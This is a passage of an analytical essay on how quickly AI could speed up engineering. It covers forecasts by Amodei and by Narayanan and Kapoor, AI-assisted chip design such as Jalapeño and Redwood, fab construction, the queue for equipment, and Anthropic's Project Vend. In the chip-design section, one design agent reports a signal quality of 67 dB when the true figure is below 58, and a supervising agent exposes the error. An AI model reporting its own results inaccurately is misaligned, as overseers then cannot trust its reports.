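People can agree on most of the limits and still disagree about how fast progress will be. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei names five factors that hold back even a very intelligent system:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a clever experimenter.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
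- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, such as laws and the rules for clinical trials.
- Nobody can break the laws of physics.

Amodei nevertheless expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives, roughly a tenfold speed-up. He uses the term for millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that a shortage of talented people is the main constraint on these discoveries. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, for example, comes from a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Many such discoveries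 don't depend on one another, so AI could work on them all at once.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in a decade, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. Both are a hundredfold speedup, but only the decade is long enough for several rounds of slow experiments, one after another. More researchers can run more chains of experiments in parallel, but this does not shorten the longest chain.

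The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a very different forecast, that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits. AlphaZero, a computer program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have needed more than two decades of a similar cycle of practice and improvement, because a car's mistakes can kill people. Organisations also hold a lot of tacit knowledge, or know-how that nobody has written down, and societies won't allow unlimited experiments on people.

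Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric power made little visible difference to productivity.

Both lists include slow experiments, missing data and regulation. The forecasts differ partly because they describe different outcomes. Amodei's tenfold figure is for biology and medicine, where new treatments generally reach patients once they exist. He is less confident about economic growth. Narayanan and Kapoor are forecasting the whole economy. For example, scientists could cure a disease within eight years even if hospitals took thirty to reorganise around AI.

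They also disagree about how much learning can happen in parallel. Narayanan and Kapoor think each industry, and sometimes each organisation, will have to go through its own trial and error.

The most important disagreement is over whether AI can change the limits themselves. Amodei thinks AI will increasingly find ways around them, for example by developing cell experiments that replace experiments on live animals, or by helping to reform clinical trials. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits are outside AI systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They add that the limits should be outside, so their forecast is partly a recommendation, which governments and companies may not follow. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay thinks even Amodei is too cautious, because it is hard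 to be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks.

Neither forecast applies directly to engineering. CRISPR is good evidence that biologists sometimes miss an idea for decades, but a company waiting for factory time already has its idea. Electrification required thousands of firms to reorganise, so its pace is weak evidence of how fast one rich and determined company could develop one product.

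Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved some way towards Amodei's question. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, for example through AI that builds better AI. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he still expected decades rather than years. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complained in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people who correctly identify a bottleneck, such as clinical trials, often stop there, when the next question should be whether drug testing can be made faster.

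Amodei's position has changed less. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*, Amodei said in July 2026 that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. He attributed this to the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it and the infrastructure around science. But Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* reports that in November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's share sale, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in less than a decade". That prediction is bolder than the 2024 essay, which expected some rare cancers to persist, and it comes from a sales pitch. Dave Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, replied that proof from randomised human trials is "the long pole in the tent", meaning the task that determines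 the finishing date.

### Work that never appears on the list

Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create Google Docs, argues in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, that an accurate list of tasks can still leave out much of what makes a project succeed. The first version of Google Docs took three people about four months, or one person-year. They fixed problems as they came up, and each could keep the whole system in mind. Newman's next company, Scalyr, spent ten years and roughly 100 person-years on a system for analysing computer logs. There, a senior engineer might look through a month of faults and spot one change that would prevent a whole category of them, which nobody could have scheduled in advance.

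People also learn from the tasks they do. An engineer who finishes one part of a program understands the rest slightly better, and twenty small insights may eventually lead to a new approach. If a separate AI agent does each part and then discards its memory, this learning is lost. In the pump project, a programmer might notice that the motor runs hot. Telling the people who are designing the housing isn't on the task list, but if nobody does it, the company may not find out until 14 weeks later.

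Newman used METR's measurements of task length to estimate when AI could run a 100-person-year software project. Getting there from tasks of about two hours would take around 16 doublings, which would end in early 2035 at seven months per doubling, or in the early 2030s at four months. Newman allowed a few more years for AI to become reliable. With METR's latest figures, about 13 doublings remain and the date is around the autumn of 2030. All of these dates depend on treating a huge project as a very long task, but Newman's main point is that the two are different.

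The objection is stronger in some fields than in others. One reader replied to Newman that a typical research project on language models lasts only three or four months, and that even the big ones are easy to split up. Designing an aircraft or building a factory is probably more like Scalyr.

Job titles also leave out some of the work. "Truck driver" sounds like one task, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that drivers also inspect the truck twice a day, secure the load, make repairs, deal with paperwork and may spend hours waiting for a loading bay. Software developers, too, do more than write code. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, cites research in which developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time writing code, depending on the study. Another study of 100,000 developers found that AI agents led them to write eight times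 as many lines of code but publish only 30 percent more releases.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap by arguing that people still have to decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it. The bottleneck has moved, as it did in the pump project. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because lines of code are a poor measure of useful work and each release may contain more than it used to. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that better AI won't do much to shrink the remaining work, since somebody has to be accountable for it. This claim depends on what customers and the law continue to demand, and it is less certain than the figures.

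### When thought becomes cheap

Managers write today's task lists knowing that expert thought is scarce and expensive. Companies make one prototype at a time partly because they can't afford to design five. If expert thought became almost free, managers might plan projects differently, and an estimate based on speeding up each task on the old list would then understate the gain.

An estimate of electricity's value based on the old factory layout would have been much too low. Factory owners who electrified saw little improvement in efficiency at first. The large gains came after they redesigned the whole layout around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised their workers. That redesign took decades of experiment, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor use the same history to argue that change will be slow. AI could help to plan a new layout much faster, but people or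 robots would still have to rebuild the factory.

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy guesses that insight and routine mental work make up about 90 percent of what holds back pure mathematics, while AI could address perhaps 30 percent of what holds back commercial aviation. Aviation also needs prototypes, physical tests, regulators' approval, new production lines and retrained pilots. Duraisamy acknowledges that these shares could change once AI passes some threshold.

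In the pump project, AI might produce five different designs in the time that people need for one. The company could order five housings and test five prototypes at once. If each design has an independent 50 percent chance of passing, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one passes in the first round, so the project usually takes 32 weeks rather than an average of 58. The chance is lower if all five designs share a mistake, which is quite likely if the same AI produced them. The plan also needs five times as many housings, assembly hours and test rigs. One company can probably buy them, but if every pump maker does the same, the suppliers' queues will get longer.

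## Chip design

A computer chip takes much longer to develop than a water pump, but far more of the work happens on a computer. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) say in *Design Conductor* that bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. They work at Verkor, which builds AI agents for chip design.

### The stages and their feedback

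| Stage | What engineers do | How they find mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Decide what the chip must do and set limits on speed, power and cost | Often only when customers use the chip |
| Architecture | Choose the main parts and how data moves between them | Software models |
| RTL (register-transfer level) | Write code that describes what the circuits do on each tick of the clock | Simulation |
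| Verification | Test the code against the specification | Simulation, mathematical proof, reprogrammable hardware |
| Physical layout | Position the components and route the wires between them | Software that checks timing and the fab's rules |
| Tape-out | Send the finished design to a fab | No new feedback |
| First samples | Wait while the fab makes a small batch | No new feedback |
| Testing | Run real programs on the samples | Measurements on real chips |
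| Revision | Correct or improve the design and send it back | Another wait for the fab |

Until a chip design is sent for manufacture, a step called tape-out, it exists only as files, and software can check most of the work. Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *CHIA*, report that steps in hardware design take from milliseconds to days. An AI agent can therefore make many mistakes without losing much time. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents extended a simple processor while a person set the goals and approved the work. The agents ran 115 simulations and 40 builds for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can rewire by loading a file. They needed only four runs on the board itself.

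Mistakes become expensive at tape-out, when the company sends its finished design to the fab. The fab prints the chip in layers, using a set of patterned plates called masks. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that a set for a 2-nanometre process costs more than $30 million. A software company can fix a bug with an update, but a chip company may have to buy new masks and wait months for new samples. This is why verification often takes more than half of a chip's budget.

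### Writing and checking the code

Around December 2025, Verkor gave its agent system, Design Conductor, a 219-word description of a simple processor. Within 12 hours the system had produced a complete layout. According to the system's own simulations, the processor would run at 1.48 GHz, slightly below the 1.6 GHz in the brief, and perform about as well as a cheap Intel processor from 2011. The layout used a model of a 7-nanometre process that was meant for universities, and no fab makes chips with that process.

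The agent made some mistakes that an experienced engineer wouldn't. It once reasoned that a signal would have a shorter path through the chip if the code had fewer dependent lines, as if a circuit ran line by line like a program. Krishna and colleagues think the cause is the large amount of ordinary software in the models' training data. Habits from programming, which AI is very good at, made it slightly worse at a related skill. But the design tools' timing reports showed that the agent was wrong, so the error wasted some computing time and did no lasting harm.

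By May 2026, with newer models, Design Conductor could start from a research paper. It took a published method for compressing a language model's working memory and designed an accelerator (a chip specialised for one kind of calculation) for it. The design had 5,129 arithmetic units and took about 80 hours, including the specification and an FPGA layout.

Krishna and colleagues now name human review as the main bottleneck, but computing time was also a limit. Verkor had too few simulation servers to test the accelerator on long texts, so its test of the full language model covered only 64 tokens, or word fragments. A larger server farm might have allowed 32,000. Faster design doesn't remove the need for these tests, and producing more designs requires more testing.

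Agents also do better with good tools. Ding, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, compared agents that wrote RTL directly with agents that first wrote ordinary C++, which a compiler turned into RTL for them to refine. Across 11 tasks, the designs that began in C++ ran 2.6 times faster on average. The compiler, which has decades of human engineering knowledge built into it, also narrowed the gap between a weaker and a stronger model. On six of the tasks, the weaker model achieved 40 percent of the stronger one's speed-up when both wrote RTL, and 95 percent when both used the compiler.

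Tests of AI-written code can be very thorough. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, agents added features to an existing processor design, which then successfully ran more than 25 trillion instructions of a standard test suite. But an agent that checks its own work can be wrong about whether it has passed.

In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) asked agents to design an analog-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a voltage into a number. Analog circuits are harder to design than digital ones because small details of the layout affect their accuracy. One agent reported a signal quality of 67 decibels, above the required 60, but its software had mishandled stray electrical effects between the wires, and the correct figure was below 58. A supervising agent, which recalculated results from the raw data, helped expose the error. The design agent then found the cause, rearranged the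 circuit and reached almost 64 decibels.

That agent finished in 18.9 hours without human help, but it had an older design to work from. Two other agents had no earlier design. The first took 26.8 hours, and the second missed the deadline despite advice from a person and a stronger model. Their circuits were also 1.6 and 2.8 times larger. Good examples are hard to share because fabs disclose the details of their manufacturing processes only under confidentiality agreements. Yoshioka could not send a commercial fab's files to a model in the cloud, and had to test models on the university's own servers. The best model passed five of six tasks and failed the one that required finding the cause of a fault.

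### Physical layout

AI has been used for longer in layout. Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to arrange the large blocks of a chip, and by 2024 Google had used it in three generations of its AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. AlphaChip doesn't choose the architecture or write the RTL.

Researchers disagree about how good AlphaChip, Google's chip layout method, is. Google's team reported in *Nature* in 2021 that the method produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, later tried to reproduce the method and found that an older search technique and commercial software generally did better. Google's researchers replied that the group had skipped the training on earlier chips and used much less computing power. Google's continued use of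 AlphaChip is good evidence that it works, but not of how much time it saves compared with the best alternatives.

Two of AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, have since founded Ricursive Intelligence. The company says it aims to go well beyond AlphaChip by building AI that designs chips from start to finish, which would then be used to train better AI.

General-purpose models were still unreliable at layout in *PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models on 353 physical design problems. The best models scored above 80 percent on textbook questions. They did worse when they had to write scripts for the two leading commercial layout programs. The top model on that task, GPT-5.5, wrote a working script on the first attempt only 46 percent of the time for one program and 42 percent for the other.

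About 92 percent of the failed scripts were near misses, with the right command but the wrong settings. The models seem to have had a grasp of the work but lacked details of the software, which few public documents cover. An agent working without help failed in the first steps of a complete layout, but with a library of scripts and advice from senior engineers, it completed layouts for three small designs that met their timing targets and broke none of the fab's rules. So the models lacked a separate skill, as the many-skills view predicts, but the scripts and advice were enough to supply it. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so the scores are probably out of date.

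### OpenAI's Jalapeño

The most impressive AI-assisted chip manufactured so far is Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom to run language models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which the company believed was a record for an advanced high-performance chip. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware that this usually takes 18 months to two years (*‘This is how AI should be used’*).

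The nine months run from the first RTL in February 2025 to tape-out in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). They exclude most of the specification and architecture work. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out.

OpenAI reported that its models improved individual circuits over the engineers' own versions, with gains of 56 percent for one type of multiplier, 21 percent for a circuit that multiplies and adds lists of numbers, and 10 percent for an accumulator. The chip's main calculating unit became 10 percent smaller. Faster testing also let engineers make major changes up to the day they froze the RTL, the code that describes the chip's logic, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

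AI's share of the time saved is harder to determine. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with making the nine-month schedule possible. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman made a more modest claim in an interview described in *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026). He said engineers gave the models parts that the engineers had already optimised, and the models searched for better settings, which saved weeks. The nine-month schedule was 9 to 15 months shorter than usual.

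Other factors could explain some of the rest. OpenAI had a very good team and spent a lot of money. Ho said the team avoided difficult new technologies, such as stacking chips. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Broadcom often reuses circuits from earlier projects, although Ho said that most of Jalapeño's RTL was new. Nobody built the same chip without AI for comparison. Ho expects future projects to go faster than they would without AI, but would not promise nine months again.

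People remained responsible for the architecture and the main trade-offs. Before tape-out, they also ran the design through the industry's standard checking software because, Ho said, "there’s no real alternative today."

The first samples arrived in May 2026, six months after tape-out. By late August a revised version was already in the fab, and it was expected to deliver about 25 percent more performance per watt and make it easier for engineers to trace what happens inside the chip. Tom's Hardware suspected oversights in the first design, since 25 percent is a large gain for a revision. But OpenAI had working chips from the first version, and the reports don't mention a fault that forced a second. Some of the improvement in tracing probably came from experience with the first samples, which engineers could not have gained from simulation.

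AI was useful again once the samples arrived. A new chip needs its own low-level software, and engineers using OpenAI's models got three unfamiliar language models running well on Jalapeño within two months. For some parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code written by human experts.

### Redwood and other designs without silicon

Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, automated more of the work. In August 2026 it announced Redwood, an accelerator for robots and drones. Two human architects wrote the specification, and AI produced the RTL, the tests and the chip's built-in software. The process took less than two weeks and produced a working version on an FPGA. The company reported no bugs in the first code it loaded onto the hardware. After a change to the specification, the system could rebuild, recheck and reload the design within 48 hours. Tests of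 the whole chip were the exception, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), because they had to wait for the design software to finish running.

Architect Labs also said that Redwood beat the Jetson Orin Nano, a small AI computer from Nvidia, by 1.75 times in speed and 3.4 times in performance per watt, but these figures are projections. A Russian report, *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, gives the measurements behind them. On the FPGA, Redwood produced 12.1 tokens a second with a small language model, less than half the Jetson's 28. The company expects 49 tokens a second from a manufactured chip, about what the FPGA version would produce if its clock ran at the Jetson's 1,020 MHz instead of 250 MHz.

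Redwood had not been through layout for a real fab, and clock speeds often fall at that stage. The Tom's Hardware article *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that the clock speed of Frostbite, Architect Labs' next processor, fell from 800 MHz in early estimates to 500 MHz in the final layout. A similar fall would leave Redwood at about 31 tokens a second, only slightly faster than the Jetson, though Redwood might still use less power.

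The agents also chose Frostbite's architecture. They read papers, built models and settled on an unusual design in which the program exposes the steps that can run in parallel. The company's staff chose the workloads the design had to handle well. The agents' first plan ran to 141 pages. After the agents had written some RTL, the company deleted the plan because many of its estimates were physically impossible. In simulation, the final design delivered 3.83 times the performance per watt of an unnamed conventional processor on 15 programs that the agents had not used for tuning.

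The most automated designs have had the least physical testing. As of early December 2026, neither Redwood nor Frostbite appears to have been fabricated, and Verkor has reported its designs only as layouts and FPGA versions. Architect Labs says it is preparing a version of Redwood for the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

### When design takes almost no time

Chip design is the part of hardware work most like programming, a field where automatic checking has helped AI improve quickly. AI's success in chip design is therefore weak evidence that it will speed up factory or laboratory work as much.

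If OpenAI had finished designing its Jalapeño chip in a day, it would still have waited about six months for samples. OpenAI planned to begin using the chip by the end of 2026, thirteen months after tape-out. Shan and colleagues report that most of the planned output is due in late 2027, around two years after tape-out. Some of that time is spent on software and on qualifying the chip for production, where AI can help, but much of it depends on manufacturing.

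An FPGA is already manufactured, so using one avoids the wait for a fab to make a new chip. But it is usually slower and less efficient than a chip made for the purpose, as Redwood's 250 MHz clock suggests. It suits testing and small numbers of devices better than a data centre.

Fast design also has less value when the new chip is only slightly better, because a 2 percent improvement isn't worth the trouble of replacing thousands of working chips. Ho doubted that OpenAI would run nine-month projects back to back, because the underlying technology would not be ready.

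### Which chips are worth making

Cheaper design could have a larger effect on the variety of chips. Many possible chips would currently sell too few units to cover their design costs. Krishna and colleagues expect AI to make more of these chips worth designing. They also think teams of 100 or more will explore many designs at once and tape out the most complex ones in three to six months. Verkor has an obvious interest in this forecast, and even Jalapeño took more than six months.

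Suppose a specialised chip earns $20 more than it costs to make. If development costs $400 million, the company must sell 20 million chips to break even. If AI eliminated every development cost except a $30 million set of masks, the company would need to sell only 1.5 million. A mistake that required a full second set would raise that to 3 million. Masks for older manufacturing processes cost much less, so the biggest increase in variety may come in chips that don't need the latest technology.

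More designs would also compete for the same fabs. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's rivals have their own AI chips or are reportedly developing them, and that Anthropic has confirmed plans to design chips in-house.

A better design can partly make up for a shortage of fab capacity by getting more work out of each chip, but designers have to choose which scarce resource to save. Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño with Rubin, Nvidia's latest AI chip, whose main dies are similar in size and made with the same manufacturing process. Jalapeño's main die can do about 23 percent fewer calculations per second at peak, but the chip needs only 700 watts, compared with 900 to 1,150 for each Rubin die. OpenAI chose to save electricity because power for its data centres was the tightest limit. A company short of fab capacity would probably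 accept higher power use in return for more calculations from each die.

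## Building factories and obtaining the equipment

Designers can get more work out of each chip, but companies still want far more AI chips than the world's fabs can make. TSMC produces over 90 percent of the most advanced chips. In October 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said demand was "far above our capability today to supply", according to Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*. The industry therefore needs more fabs. TSMC has published target dates for its Arizona plants since 2020, so we can compare its plans with what happened.

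### From an empty site to full output

A chipmaker first chooses a site with enough land, water and electricity, and applies for permits. Builders put up the shell and fit out the clean room, a hall with heavily filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Specialist crews then install the production machines, called tools. Semiconductor Digest describes a large fab with 40,000 square metres of clean room, 2,000 tools and more than 50,000 connections between the tools and their supplies. Engineers qualify the fab by making test chips until the process meets its specification. They then increase production and raise the yield, the share of chips that work.

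TSMC (2020) announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, with construction to start in 2021 and production in 2024. Construction began in April 2021. By July 2023, the company could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment and had postponed production to 2025, according to Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*. *TSMC complains it can’t find enough skilled workers* (Gordon, 2023) reported that the chairman said he might have to fly in engineers from Taiwan. Volume production started in the last quarter of 2024, earlier than the revised schedule and about three and a half years after construction began (TSMC, 2026).

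| Arizona fab | Construction began | Tools arrive | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | April 2021 | Installation under way in mid-2023 | Late 2024 |
| Second | By December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (expected) |
| Third | 2025 | September 2027 (planned) | – |
| Fourth | Site preparation under way in July 2026 | – | – |

The dates for installing tools in the later fabs come from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). In October 2026 crews were installing equipment in the second fab, and TSMC expected production slightly earlier than previously planned, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) reports that the second fab is a year ahead of schedule. That must refer to a schedule set after the original one, because TSMC (2022) first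 expected production in 2026.

TSMC may have chosen some of the delay. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that the timing of new investment in Arizona depends on the market, and in 2023 the market for AI chips was much smaller. But even now, when TSMC is in a hurry, the second building, which was finished by January 2026, will start volume production at least a year and a half after its completion.

In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, and that there are "no shortcuts". He was answering a question about a possible competitor, so he had a reason to make the job sound hard, but his figures match the Arizona dates fairly well.

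A new manufacturing process takes longer still. TSMC needs five to seven years in all to develop the technology, build the capacity and increase production for A14, the generation it plans to introduce in 2028, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). If an AI designs a better circuit, an existing fab can make it, but a better transistor may require most of those steps.

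### How yield improves

Extra thought could help most at the stage of raising the yield, the share of chips without a defect. In the simplest textbook model, defects land at random on the wafer, the disc of silicon that a fab cuts into chips. If there are D defects per square centimetre and each chip has an area of A square centimetres, the yield is e^(−A×D).

| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
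|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

The smaller chip is about the size of a phone processor, and the larger one is close to the size of the biggest AI chips. If engineers halve the defects from 0.2 to 0.1, the fab gets more than twice as many working AI chips from the same machines, so thought can substitute for equipment here. Real gains are smaller, because designers include spare circuits that let a chip work despite some defects.

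Engineers first have to find the causes of defects. A gas line might be slightly contaminated, or one machine might drift out of adjustment every few days. They form a hypothesis, change something and check the next wafers. Those wafers take months to go through all the steps, although engineers can inspect them along the way. AI could suggest better hypotheses and get more out of each measurement, but it can't make the wafers move through the steps much faster.

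A new fab can also match an older fab's yield by copying its process. The first Arizona plant uses a process that TSMC had already refined in Taiwan, and City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes its yields as comparable to those in Taiwan. TSMC prefers Taiwanese sites for its newest processes so that production engineers can work closely with the researchers. Much of the learning also happens before volume production. In July 2026, test versions of a memory circuit made with the A14 process had a yield of close to 90 percent, two years before the planned start of volume production. This work overlaps with construction, so speeding it up may not make a fab open any sooner.

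### Why some countries build faster

Comparing countries is a rough way to separate physical limits from other limits. TrendForce cites a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The fabs took an average of 682 days to go from groundbreaking to production.

| Place | Average days from groundbreaking to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
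| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| United States | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

On average, an American fab took five months longer than a Japanese one. More recent figures from Exyte, a company that builds fabs, show a much bigger gap. Semiconductor Digest reports them as about 20 months for one very large fab in Taiwan, 34 months for Europe and 38 months for the United States. Unlike CSET's figures, these include design and permits. They also compare a single fast project in Taiwan with typical projects elsewhere, so they probably exaggerate the difference.

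Silicon behaves the same way in Arizona and Taiwan, and fabs in both places buy their tools from the same few manufacturers, so most of the gap in speed must come from permits, labour, local suppliers and experience. TechSpot names experience as the main reason for Taiwan's speed. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* reports that nobody had built a large fab in the United States for more than 20 years, so few American builders knew how to build one.

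CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* argues that American fabs also need help from regulators to open on time. Work on TSMC's third Arizona fab had to wait for a permit, and the company started within hours of receiving it, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*. An AI could have written the application in a day, but officials would still have had to approve it.

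Hartware reports that TSMC has cut the time it needs to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five as it gained experience with local suppliers and rules. These estimates seem to cover only part of the job, since the same article gives up to three years for the first American project.

If AI could give every builder in America the equivalent of Taiwan's experience, and American officials approved everything as quickly as Taiwan's do, construction would take 20 months instead of 38 by Exyte's figures, which is nearly twice as fast. Going faster would mean outperforming the best builders in the world today, which may well be possible, since nobody has shown how much of the 20 months is physically necessary. Concrete has to harden, but builders could make more of a fab in sections off-site, or have more crews working at once if there were enough trained people.

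### The queue for machines

Buying equipment for a fab involves specifying what the equipment must do, finding suppliers, negotiating, waiting for delivery and inspecting what arrives. AI can speed up the first three steps and help with the paperwork and measurements in the last. For scarce equipment, though, the wait for delivery is usually much longer than all the other steps combined.

The scarcest machines in a fab use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. ASML expects demand for its lithography systems to exceed what it can make in 2027 and 2028, even though it is increasing output substantially. Some customers already want to place orders for 2030.

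TSMC nevertheless said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. It plans its capacity with tool suppliers well in advance, so it already has a place in the queue. In April, when Wei described supply as very tight, even TSMC was trying to get equipment delivered sooner. A new company with no orders would be in a far worse position, even if it had a very capable AI. The AI could help most by predicting years ahead which machines the company will need.

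ASML also has to wait for deliveries, including the mirrors in its EUV machines, which come from a single German company, Zeiss. Suppose a set of mirrors takes 18 months to make, and ASML then needs another 12 months to assemble the rest of the machine. Doubling its assembly speed would cut the time for a new order from 30 months to 24, and even instant assembly would only cut it to 18.

The limit can be even further back in the supply chain, in the materials used to make the equipment. China restricts exports of rare-earth metals, which some chipmaking equipment contains. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC has begun looking into machines that use less of them. For chemicals and gases such as helium, TSMC keeps stocks and buys from several regions. This works for helium because it has more than one source, but chipmakers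 can't stockpile EUV machines because every machine ASML makes already has a buyer.

A rich company can often pay to get its equipment sooner, but that doesn't mean the whole industry can. Suppose ASML makes 70 machines in a year and its customers want 90. If one customer pays extra for early delivery, another waits longer, and the total delivered is still 70. A forecaster can reasonably assume that a company can outbid its competitors when estimating how much AI will accelerate that company's project, but not when estimating how much it will accelerate all of engineering.

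Memory makers are competing for the same equipment. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor to supply data quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, memory manufacturers accounted for 46 percent of ASML's equipment sales, and ASML expected its memory-related sales to rise by about 75 percent over the year. TSMC's 3-nanometre process makes both AI processors and the chips at the base of HBM stacks, so producing more HBM can leave less capacity for processors. Wei said in April that higher memory prices were hurting demand for PCs and cheaper smartphones.

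Finished chips also need electricity. In 2025, buyers of large transformers, which change the voltage of power from the grid, commonly waited two to four years. The leading makers of gas turbines had sold much of their output years ahead. They had reason to expand cautiously, because a new turbine factory takes years to pay for itself and demand might fall in the meantime.

High prices increase supply over several years. ASML expects revenue from EUV machines to grow by more than 45 percent in 2026, though some of that growth may come from higher prices per machine. It is also considering further expansion. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, up from about $41 billion in 2025.

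Chipmakers can also get more out of the machines they have. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips, and ASML is selling many upgrades that make installed machines more productive. AI could probably add capacity soonest here, because the equipment is already in place.

### AI in the fab and in purchasing

In January 2026, Wei gave a rare figure for AI's contribution inside fabs, saying it had improved productivity by 1 or 2 percent, a gain he called free to TSMC. For a company with fifty equal fabs, a 2 percent improvement would add the output of one more fab. That is worth billions of dollars, but it is far smaller than the speed-ups in chip design.

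One reason is that the best fabs were already very efficient before modern AI arrived. Engineers have used statistics to control manufacturing for nearly a century, and fab software already assigns wafers to machines. The figure comes from a chief executive's remark, not a controlled measurement. Leading AI models have improved a great deal since January, so TSMC could be getting more from AI by now, but matching what a new fab adds would take a far larger improvement.

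Most evidence of how well AI buys and sells comes from much smaller businesses. In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in spring 2025. The model ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people moved the goods. It was good at finding suppliers, and quickly found two when an employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. But it also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let employees talk it into discounts, and the shop lost money.

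In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better tools for tracking stock and costs, and they mostly stopped losing money. Much of the improvement came from routine procedures, such as making the model check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. The agents still nearly agreed to a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which would have broken a 1958 American law, until an employee warned them.

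Project Vend's snack shop is a poor guide to buying lithography machines, especially since models are now much stronger and a chipmaker would have lawyers and engineers check its contracts. The project does suggest that AI is better at finding suppliers than at bargaining with them, which fits its uneven abilities in other fields. But even with an excellent negotiator, the chipmaker would still have to wait for a machine that ASML can't deliver until 2029.

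AI would be more useful to a company that could redesign its plans around a shortage. A buyer usually asks for the part on the list, but an engineer who understands the whole project might notice that a different transformer would work and is available this year. People already make such substitutions, but checking hundreds of alternatives takes expert time that few purchasing departments have.

### Commitments and factory data

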